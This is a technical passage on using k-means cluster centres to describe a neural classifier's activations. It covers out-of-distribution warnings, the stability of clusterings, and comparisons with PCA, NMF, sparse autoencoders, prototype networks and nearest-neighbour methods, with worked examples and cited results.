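A surrogate that fails on unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if it comes with a reliable warning. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether unusual images take paths that are rare in the training data. They reduced each layer's activations to six statistics, including the mean, maximum and the vector's length, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them instead of using k-means centres. If an image's statistics are too unlikely at some layer, the method marks that layer as unfamiliar in the path. It raises an alarm if the resulting path is rare enough.

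The method was tested on networks trained on portraits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, each against seven collections of outside images. The average AUROC for ranking familiar images above outside ones was 0.97 for all three networks. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, the method missed 6 to 7 per cent of the outside images. A simple warning based on the network's highest class probability missed 21 to 72 per cent.

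Most of the seven outside collections were very different from the training data, and two were pure noise. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using random images from the same source as a third collection. The results show that activations can reveal very unusual images, but subtle changes, such as a new camera, may be much harder to detect.

### Distance from the nearest centre

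The centres themselves offer a simpler warning, the distance

s(h) = min_k ‖h − μ_k‖.

We can set a distance threshold that most familiar images stay below, and distrust the surrogate for images above it. In the bird example, the vector (4, 30) would clearly exceed the threshold, because its distance is 21.2, while the training vectors have distances of at most 1.

A common refinement is the Mahalanobis distance,

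d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of class c and Σ the covariance within classes. It gives more weight to directions in which familiar vectors hardly vary. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a second signal, the variance of the distances across classes. Neural collapse suggests why this could help. In the ideal case, a familiar vector is at its own class average and at the same distance K from the C − 1 others, so the variance of its squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². A vector equally far from every average has a variance of zero.

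Kim and Yoon tested three ImageNet networks on five collections of outside images. The first method below uses only the network's probabilities, and the rest use vectors rescaled to length 1.

| Warning | Average AUROC (%) | Outside images missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.8 | 47.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance and variance | 88.6 | 44.7 |

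Plain Euclidean distance achieved an AUROC of 87.4 per cent, so most of the benefit comes simply from measuring distance. The variance alone reached only 59.9 per cent. Even the best method missed almost half of the outside images on average. It did much worse when they resembled the familiar classes, and it missed 76 per cent of the hardest collection.

These tests check whether an image comes from another dataset, not whether the surrogate disagrees with the network. The vector (8, 30) is as far from familiar data as (4, 30), but both bird models classify it as a waterbird. The models disagree on (4, 9), although it is only 3 away from its nearest centre. Distance also cannot reveal anything the encoder has discarded.

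A stricter threshold for agreement itself is the distance from a centre to the network's nearest decision boundary. Suppose an input's hidden vector is closer to its nearest centre than this distance, and the centre's label matches the class the network gives that centre. The two models must then agree, even if the input is unfamiliar, because the guarantee depends only on the centres and the linear classifier. In 512 dimensions, however, very few vectors may be that close to a centre.

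### Would another run give the same clusters?

A cluster of gulls at sea is weak evidence about a network if it disappears when someone repeats the analysis. The clusters may change with the random starting centres, with the sample of images, or with the random choices made in training the network. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines instability as the average distance between clusterings of different samples. One such distance is

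d(C, C′) = min_π (1/n) · (number of images i with C(i) ≠ π(C′(i))),

where C(i) is the cluster of image i in the first run, C′(i) its cluster in the second, and π a renumbering of the second run's clusters. The renumbering is necessary because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. If two runs assign six images to clusters 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, the best renumbering leaves one image that differs, and the distance is 1/6. When the runs used different images, one can first assign all the images to the nearest centre of each run.

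Clusters can be stable without being meaningful. Von Luxburg explains that, given enough data, the best k-means solution is stable for any number of centres, even the wrong one, unless several solutions are equally good. In the example with two classes and two kinds of weather, the best pooled clustering would split the images by weather every time, but the surrogate would match the network for only half the images.

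Too many centres often make the result unstable. If the data form two well-separated groups and there are three centres, some runs split one group and some split the other. When each class is clustered separately, such a split may leave fidelity unchanged, but the extra centres are then partly arbitrary, so it helps to measure the stability of each cluster separately. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) does this over 20 runs by dividing the number of members that two matched clusters share by the number that belong to either. This is useful for rare groups, which an overall average can hide.

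To measure stability in the penultimate layers of three ImageNet networks, Fel and colleagues extracted centres from different subsets of a class's images, matched them and compared their directions by cosine similarity. On their scale, where lower means more stable, k-means scored 0.04 to 0.08 and principal component analysis scored 0.38 to 0.43. This is encouraging, but the measure favours k-means because the centres of a single class tend to point in similar directions, so even poorly matched centres can have a high cosine similarity. Comparing which images are grouped together would be a stricter test.

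Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) made such comparisons in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, using tabular data rather than activations. Over 100 repeats, k-means++ was among the two most stable clustering methods on average. In a separate test of classifiers and regression models, models with more accurate predictions did not tend to give more stable rankings of the important features. The clusters themselves should therefore be checked even when accuracy or fidelity is high.

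*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) tested whether a conclusion about unfamiliar data depends on the clustering's random start. It clustered features of one language model's reasoning into four groups, repeated this from 50 random starts, and each time assigned 251 pieces of reasoning from another family of models to the clusters. In 42 of the 50 runs, the largest share of these pieces fell into the same cluster as in the original analysis. One could run the same test on a classifier by repeatedly clustering its activation vectors and assigning shifted images to the clusters.

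Retraining a network changes its activation space, so the old and new cluster centres cannot be compared number by number. One can still compare how the two networks group the same images, but no one seems to have measured this directly for k-means on a classifier's penultimate layer. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025), which uses Gaussian mixtures to cluster neurons of the mouse visual cortex by what a trained model has learned about them. With more clusters, the mixtures became very sensitive to their random starts, and the results varied even more between retrained models.

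Some structure may persist even if the individual clusters do not. Sparse autoencoders describe activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained them from 96 random starts and found that the unstable directions rarely reappeared individually but together spanned much the same space each time. K-means centres might also change individually while together covering the same range of variation.

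Versions of a large network saved late in training could provide a first check that takes less compute than retraining. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* that predictions varied more between such versions for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. Clustering each version's activations would show which groups of images stay together. Because the versions share a training history, this check would probably underestimate the differences between independently trained networks.

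### Checking the centres on shifted data

Before relying on a set of centres for new kinds of input, one can check them as follows:

1. **Keep the surrogate fixed.** Choose the centres, their classes and any distance threshold before looking at the results. Then collect a separate test set for each expected change, such as a new camera, another season or a higher share of a rare group, and one set of ordinary new images for comparison.
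2. **Measure fidelity on each set.** This requires no correct labels. With 1,000 images and a fidelity of 90 per cent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Report rare groups separately, and compare the result with always giving the network's most frequent answer.
3. **Relate disagreement to distance.** Sort the images by their distance from the nearest centre and compute fidelity for each tenth. If it drops at large distances, use the network alone beyond that point. If the models often disagree at small distances too, a distance warning will not be enough.
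4. **Repeat the clustering.** Use new random starts and new samples, and retrained networks where possible. Assign the shifted images to the clusters from each run, and keep only the conclusions that recur in nearly all of them.
5. **Look for the cause of any drop.** Add some of the shifted images to the clustering data, compute new centres and measure fidelity on the remaining shifted images. If fidelity recovers, the old centres probably did not cover the new data. If it doesn't, try more centres, and check whether the network depends on a feature that varies too little to form its own cluster.
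6. **Test reliance again.** If the prototypes suggest that the network uses the background, change the background in the shifted images too.

Each result applies only to the kind of change tested. In another experiment, Friedman and colleagues simplified the bracket network by letting it attend to only one position at a time. The simplified network matched the original well on both familiar and new patterns, but the two diverged on deeper nesting, where the simplified one was slightly more accurate. Predictions based on it would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

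## When would another compact description serve better?

A k-means surrogate describes each image by one stored vector, the nearest centre. Other methods also store a list of vectors, but they describe each image as a weighted sum of several of them. This works better for images that share some properties and differ in others, although the stored vectors are harder to interpret as typical cases.

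### One problem, different constraints

Let the activation vectors of n images be the rows of a matrix H. The aim is to approximate H by a product of two smaller matrices:

H ≈ ZD.

D is the dictionary, a list of k vectors, each as long as an activation vector. Row i of Z is the code of image i. Its k coefficients give the amount of each dictionary entry in the approximation of h_i. In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues show that the common ways of extracting concepts from a network all minimise the total squared error ‖H − ZD‖² and differ only in their constraints:

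- **k-means**: each code has a single 1, and the rest are zeros. The dictionary entries are the centres, and the error is φ.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)**: the entries are at right angles to one another, and the coefficients can be any numbers.
- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)**: neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so entries can add up but never cancel out.
- **Sparse autoencoders**: a small network computes the code from the activation vector, and only a limited number of coefficients may differ from zero. The dictionary often has more entries than an activation vector has numbers.

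### Ten yes-or-no features

Suppose images have ten independent features, such as "has a hooked bill" or "is at sea", each present in half of them. Each feature adds a vector of length 1 to h, and the ten vectors are at right angles to one another. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different activation vectors. K-means needs 1,024 centres to reproduce them all, while a dictionary needs only ten directions, plus ten zeros and ones per image to record which features are present. If each vector has 512 entries, the centres take up 524,288 numbers and the directions 5,120.

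Using fewer centres leaves a large error. With one centre, the average squared distance is 2.5, because each of the ten features contributes 0.25. Splitting the images by one feature removes only a tenth of this error, and splitting them by five removes half but requires 32 centres.

PCA would find the ten-dimensional space that contains the vectors, but it could not identify which directions in it correspond to features, because the vectors vary equally in every direction within that space. To identify them, NMF also assumes that features only add up, and sparse autoencoders assume that few are present at once.

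A network's decisions can be much easier to reproduce than its vectors. Suppose the network outputs class A when at least six of ten features are present, and class B otherwise. Each feature has an average value of 0.66 in class A and 0.40 in class B. The nearest-centre rule then chooses A whenever more than 5.3 features are present, so two centres match the network on all 1,024 combinations. However, the image nearest to the centre of class A has all ten features, which is true of only one of the 386 combinations in the class, so anyone who saw this image as the prototype would mistake an extreme case for a typical one.

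Graded quantities cause a similar problem. If brightness varies evenly from 0 to 1 and moves h along a line, one coefficient records it exactly. Using the nearest of k evenly spaced centres instead gives a brightness that is off by up to 1/(2k), so it takes 50 centres to get within 0.01. Those centres would also make a continuous range look like 50 separate kinds of image.

### Matrix factorisation

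Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the penultimate layers of three ImageNet networks, fitting a separate dictionary for each of ten classes. The table gives their results for ResNet50. Lower is better in the first and last columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero (%) | Distance of reconstructions from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.36 |
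| NMF | 0.57 | 44 | 0.29 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95 | 0.29 |

The 95 per cent figure for k-means implies 20 entries per class, with one used for each image. NMF used about 11 of the 20 for an average image, so its lower error comes with a longer description. In the stability test, NMF scored 0.14 to 0.17, between k-means and PCA. Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested how well PCA, NMF and k-means reconstructions preserve a network's output. They replaced the activation vector for each region of an image with its approximation, then ran the rest of the network. With dictionaries of 5 to 50 entries per class, PCA had the highest fidelity, NMF was close behind, and k-means had the lowest. KMEx's good results are compatible with this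 finding because KMEx compares the original activation vector with the centres, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced the original vectors with the centres.

They also tested how well people understand the dictionary entries. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five rows of example images showed the same concept. Someone guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

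| Network and images | NMF (%) | k-means (%) | PCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

PCA reproduced the network best but made the least sense to people. The difference between NMF and k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With 157 participants in nine groups, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. It also measured only whether people could recognise a concept, which they may do even if the network doesn't use it.

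The main practical advantage of NMF is that it can divide a class score into parts. If u is what the approximation leaves out, so that h = Σ_j z_j d_j + u, the score of class c is

w_c · h + b_c = Σ_j z_j (w_c · d_j) + w_c · u + b_c.

Suppose a gull has a coefficient of 2 for a "bill" entry and 1 for a "sea" entry, and the products of these entries with the waterbird weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The bill then contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the waterbird score, and the sea contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The term w_c · u is the part of the score that the dictionary leaves unexplained. With k-means, the sum has a single term, the contribution of the whole centre, so the contributions of the bill and the sea are not separated.

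This division also separates what describes an image from what affects its score. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may help reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard without helping the network recognise the dog. Deletion tests remove entries one at a time and track the fall in the score. Fel and colleagues prove that, in the penultimate layer, ranking the entries by z_j (w_c · d_j) gives the best order for these tests.

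Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared their cluster paths with CRAFT, a method based on NMF, on the network that classifies hair colour. For blond hair, both methods picked out warm colours. CRAFT showed where these colours were in the picture and ranked their importance. The clusters showed which portraits the network treats alike, including several of brown-haired people against warm backgrounds that it had misclassified as blond. The researchers based this comparison on their own reading of the images and did not score either method.

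### Sparse autoencoders

Few studies compare k-means directly with sparse autoencoders. *SplInterp* (2025) compared them on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The autoencoders consistently had a lower squared error than k-means, but a higher one than k-means with one added direction per cluster. This extended version of k-means describes each point by its cluster's centre and its position along the line on which the cluster varies most. It could suit a classifier whose classes are well separated but contain differences of degree, though a test with three clusters in two dimensions is weak evidence about a layer with 512 dimensions.

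Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of four large image models better than two variants of NMF with equally sparse codes. They left k-means out of the comparison because its sparsity is fixed. But when they trained an autoencoder on the same data from different random starts and matched the dictionary entries between pairs of runs, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5. They suggest that roughly half of the concepts reappear and the rest are new, though the average would be the same if every entry had turned by 60 degrees. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the instability theoretically and propose a more stable version with a lower reconstruction error.

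In the 2025 paper's archetypal autoencoder, each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of activation vectors, with no negative weights. A k-means centre is a special case in which all images in the cluster have equal weight and all other images have zero weight. According to the paper, this restriction makes autoencoders about as stable as the classical methods.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the evidence for this. Runs that start from the same dictionary can end up with similar entries without converging on anything. Cosine similarity also makes entries look stable if they just stay near the average of the data. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. The stability scores of k-means centres have the same weakness.

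Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more favourable account of sparse autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They theorise that activations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them, starting with the most common. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the content of a text. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA.

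They also found that k-means clusters only get smaller as their number grows, while larger autoencoders keep broad features and add narrow ones. One of their dictionaries has entries for "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", and all three can apply to the same text. K-means assigns each text to one cluster, so it cannot have one cluster for all texts about food and another for those about potatoes.

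These results come from text embeddings, and the penultimate layer of an image classifier may behave differently. The largest dictionary is also far from compact, with about 403 million numbers at 3,072 per entry. Each text uses at most 128 entries, so its description is short, but nobody could look through the whole dictionary as they could look through 50 centres.

### Networks trained to use prototypes

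Prototype networks differ from all these methods because their prototypes are part of the network and take part in its training. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, classifies an image in three steps:

1. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image.
2. The network compares each prototype with every region, converts the distances into similarities, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
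3. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to give the class scores.

Training can include the k-means objective. *ProtoTEx*, which compares whole texts with prototypes, adds the average squared distance from each text to its nearest prototype, φ/n, to the classification loss. While k-means only moves the centres, ProtoTEx also changes the encoder so that the texts gather around the prototypes. With 20 prototypes, it detected propaganda in news sentences with an average F1 score of 0.75, where F1 combines precision and recall. BART-large, the language model it was built on, reached the same score with an ordinary classifier. As with ProtoPNet, however, the prototypes explain the new network rather than an existing one.

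They may explain even that network less well than they seem to. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with a network that distinguishes two penguin species. The table shows the network's five prototypes and how similar each is to one photograph.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
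|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, and the royal penguin scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115. If the explanation lists only the most similar prototype, it attributes the answer to the royal's beak. But another image could have the same similarity of 8 to the royal's beak, and similarities of 6 to the emperor's beak and 7 to the neck patch. The emperor penguin would then score 137 and the royal 115, but the explanation would still list only the royal's beak.

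Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that guarantee the answer. They list prototypes in order of similarity, so no unlisted prototype can be more similar than the last one on the list. They give every unlisted prototype the value within this limit that most favours another class. If the original class still scores highest, the list is sufficient. In the penguin example, the royal's beak and the emperor's neck patch are enough. No other similarity can exceed 3, so in the worst case the emperor penguin scores 81 and the royal penguin 95.

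For real networks, the lists are much longer. The next table gives the average number of prototypes needed. Each network began with ten prototypes per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for the bird photographs.

| Images | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CUB-200 birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

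ProtoPNet's usual explanation of about ten prototypes is therefore almost never sufficient on most of these datasets. The test is strict because it also covers combinations of similarities that real images may never produce. When the explanation used exact distances between image regions and prototypes instead of a ranked list, an average of 6.6 distances was enough for correct answers on CIFAR-10. On the bird images, correct answers needed 671 distances and wrong ones all 98,000.

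*Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2025) tries to describe a whole ProtoPNet by rules such as "if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and 22 is absent, the bird is a black-billed cuckoo". On ten bird species, 71 rules reproduced 70 per cent of the network's decisions, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the test set had only about 80 images. Some of the mismatches probably arise because the rules reduce graded similarities to "present" or "absent".

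A nearest-centre rule allows a much shorter guarantee. Suppose an activation vector is r from a centre, and the closest centre of any other class is R from that same centre. By the triangle inequality, every centre of another class is at least R − r from the vector. If r is less than R/2, then R − r is greater than r, so the surrogate must choose the first centre's class. In the two-entry bird example, (2, 2) is 1.41 from the landbird centre (1, 1), which is 3 from the nearest waterbird centre. Since 1.41 is less than 1.5, this one distance is enough to show that the surrogate answers "landbird". But the guarantee covers only the surrogate's answer, and vectors in real clusters may often be farther than R/2 from their centre.

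### Keeping every activation vector

One can also store all the training vectors instead of summarising them. Deep k-nearest neighbours (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this for several layers. For a new image, it finds the most similar training images at each layer and checks whether their labels agree with the network's answer.

As Kroeger and Bindschaedler point out, the neighbour method has to store a vector for every training image at every layer, while k-means stores only the centres. The neighbour method usually also needs an index for fast searching, but it avoids the long clustering step and doesn't average rare images together with others. In the bird example, the pooled centres misclassified (2, 2), but the neighbour method gives the network's answer because the nearest training vector is the landbird at (1, 1).

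Storing every training vector doesn't solve the problems that come from measuring distance in every direction. For example, the two training vectors nearest to (4, 9) are both landbirds, although the network classifies that point as a waterbird.

An image's nearest neighbours show which images the network treats as similar to it, whereas clusters show how the network groups the whole collection. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used both methods on the network trained with coloured patches. They looked up the 75 nearest training images for each test image. At every layer, over 90 per cent of the neighbours of images with red patches also had red patches. This agreed with the clusters, and both results are correlational.

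There is little evidence on whether centres or nearest neighbours are more accurate. In the propaganda experiment, nearest neighbours had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for ProtoTEx, but ProtoTEx's encoder had been adapted to its prototypes. Deep k-nearest neighbours missed 38 to 84 per cent of the images in Kroeger and Bindschaedler's collections of outside images, far more than the pair's own warning based on rare paths. But that warning doesn't use k-means centres, so the result doesn't show that centres would do as well.

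### Choosing for a purpose

Cluster centres are the natural choice when the activations form a few well-separated groups and most of the variation lies between them, as it does between classes after long training. Each centre then describes the members of its group well, and a dictionary that describes each activation as a mix of several entries adds little. Principal components would be harder to interpret, because one component can separate several groups at once.

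**Auditing by example.** Because k-means puts every image in exactly one cluster, an auditor can report the size and error rate of each cluster, and the figures add up to the totals for the whole collection. Codes with several entries produce overlapping groups. An auditor can avoid the overlap by assigning each image to the entry that contributes most to its score, as Fel and colleagues did with NMF. The network was right on only 40 per cent of the images in which "a pile of round, yellow objects" contributed most to the lemon score. This grouping follows the score but ignores the other contributions.

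K-means has few settings and doesn't require training another network, so it is a sensible first test for anyone who plans to use a sparse autoencoder, such as the one Peng and colleagues trained on 90 million texts. If 50 centres already reveal the subgroup of interest, the autoencoder's larger dictionary is worth training only if it adds something more, such as combinations of features or a better account of the score.

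When activations combine several features or vary by degree, NMF or a sparse autoencoder is usually the better choice, because the same dictionary entry can appear in many images and in different amounts. PCA is enough if the aim is only to preserve the activations or the network's outputs. If the activations form separate groups with a few strong graded differences within them, cluster centres with one or two added directions may be a good compromise.

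A dictionary of directions serves better for causal claims, because it lets a researcher change one entry and leave the rest of the code alone. Removing entry j changes the score of class c by exactly −z_j (w_c · d_j). Moving between two cluster centres changes everything that differs between their clusters. In the ten-feature example, moving from the centre of class A to that of class B reduces all ten features at once, so the change in the decision doesn't show what any one of them does.

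Even a single entry may combine several meanings. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, an entry was active for both mathematical transformations and the robots of the Transformers films. Removing that entry would show that it matters, but not which of its meanings matters.
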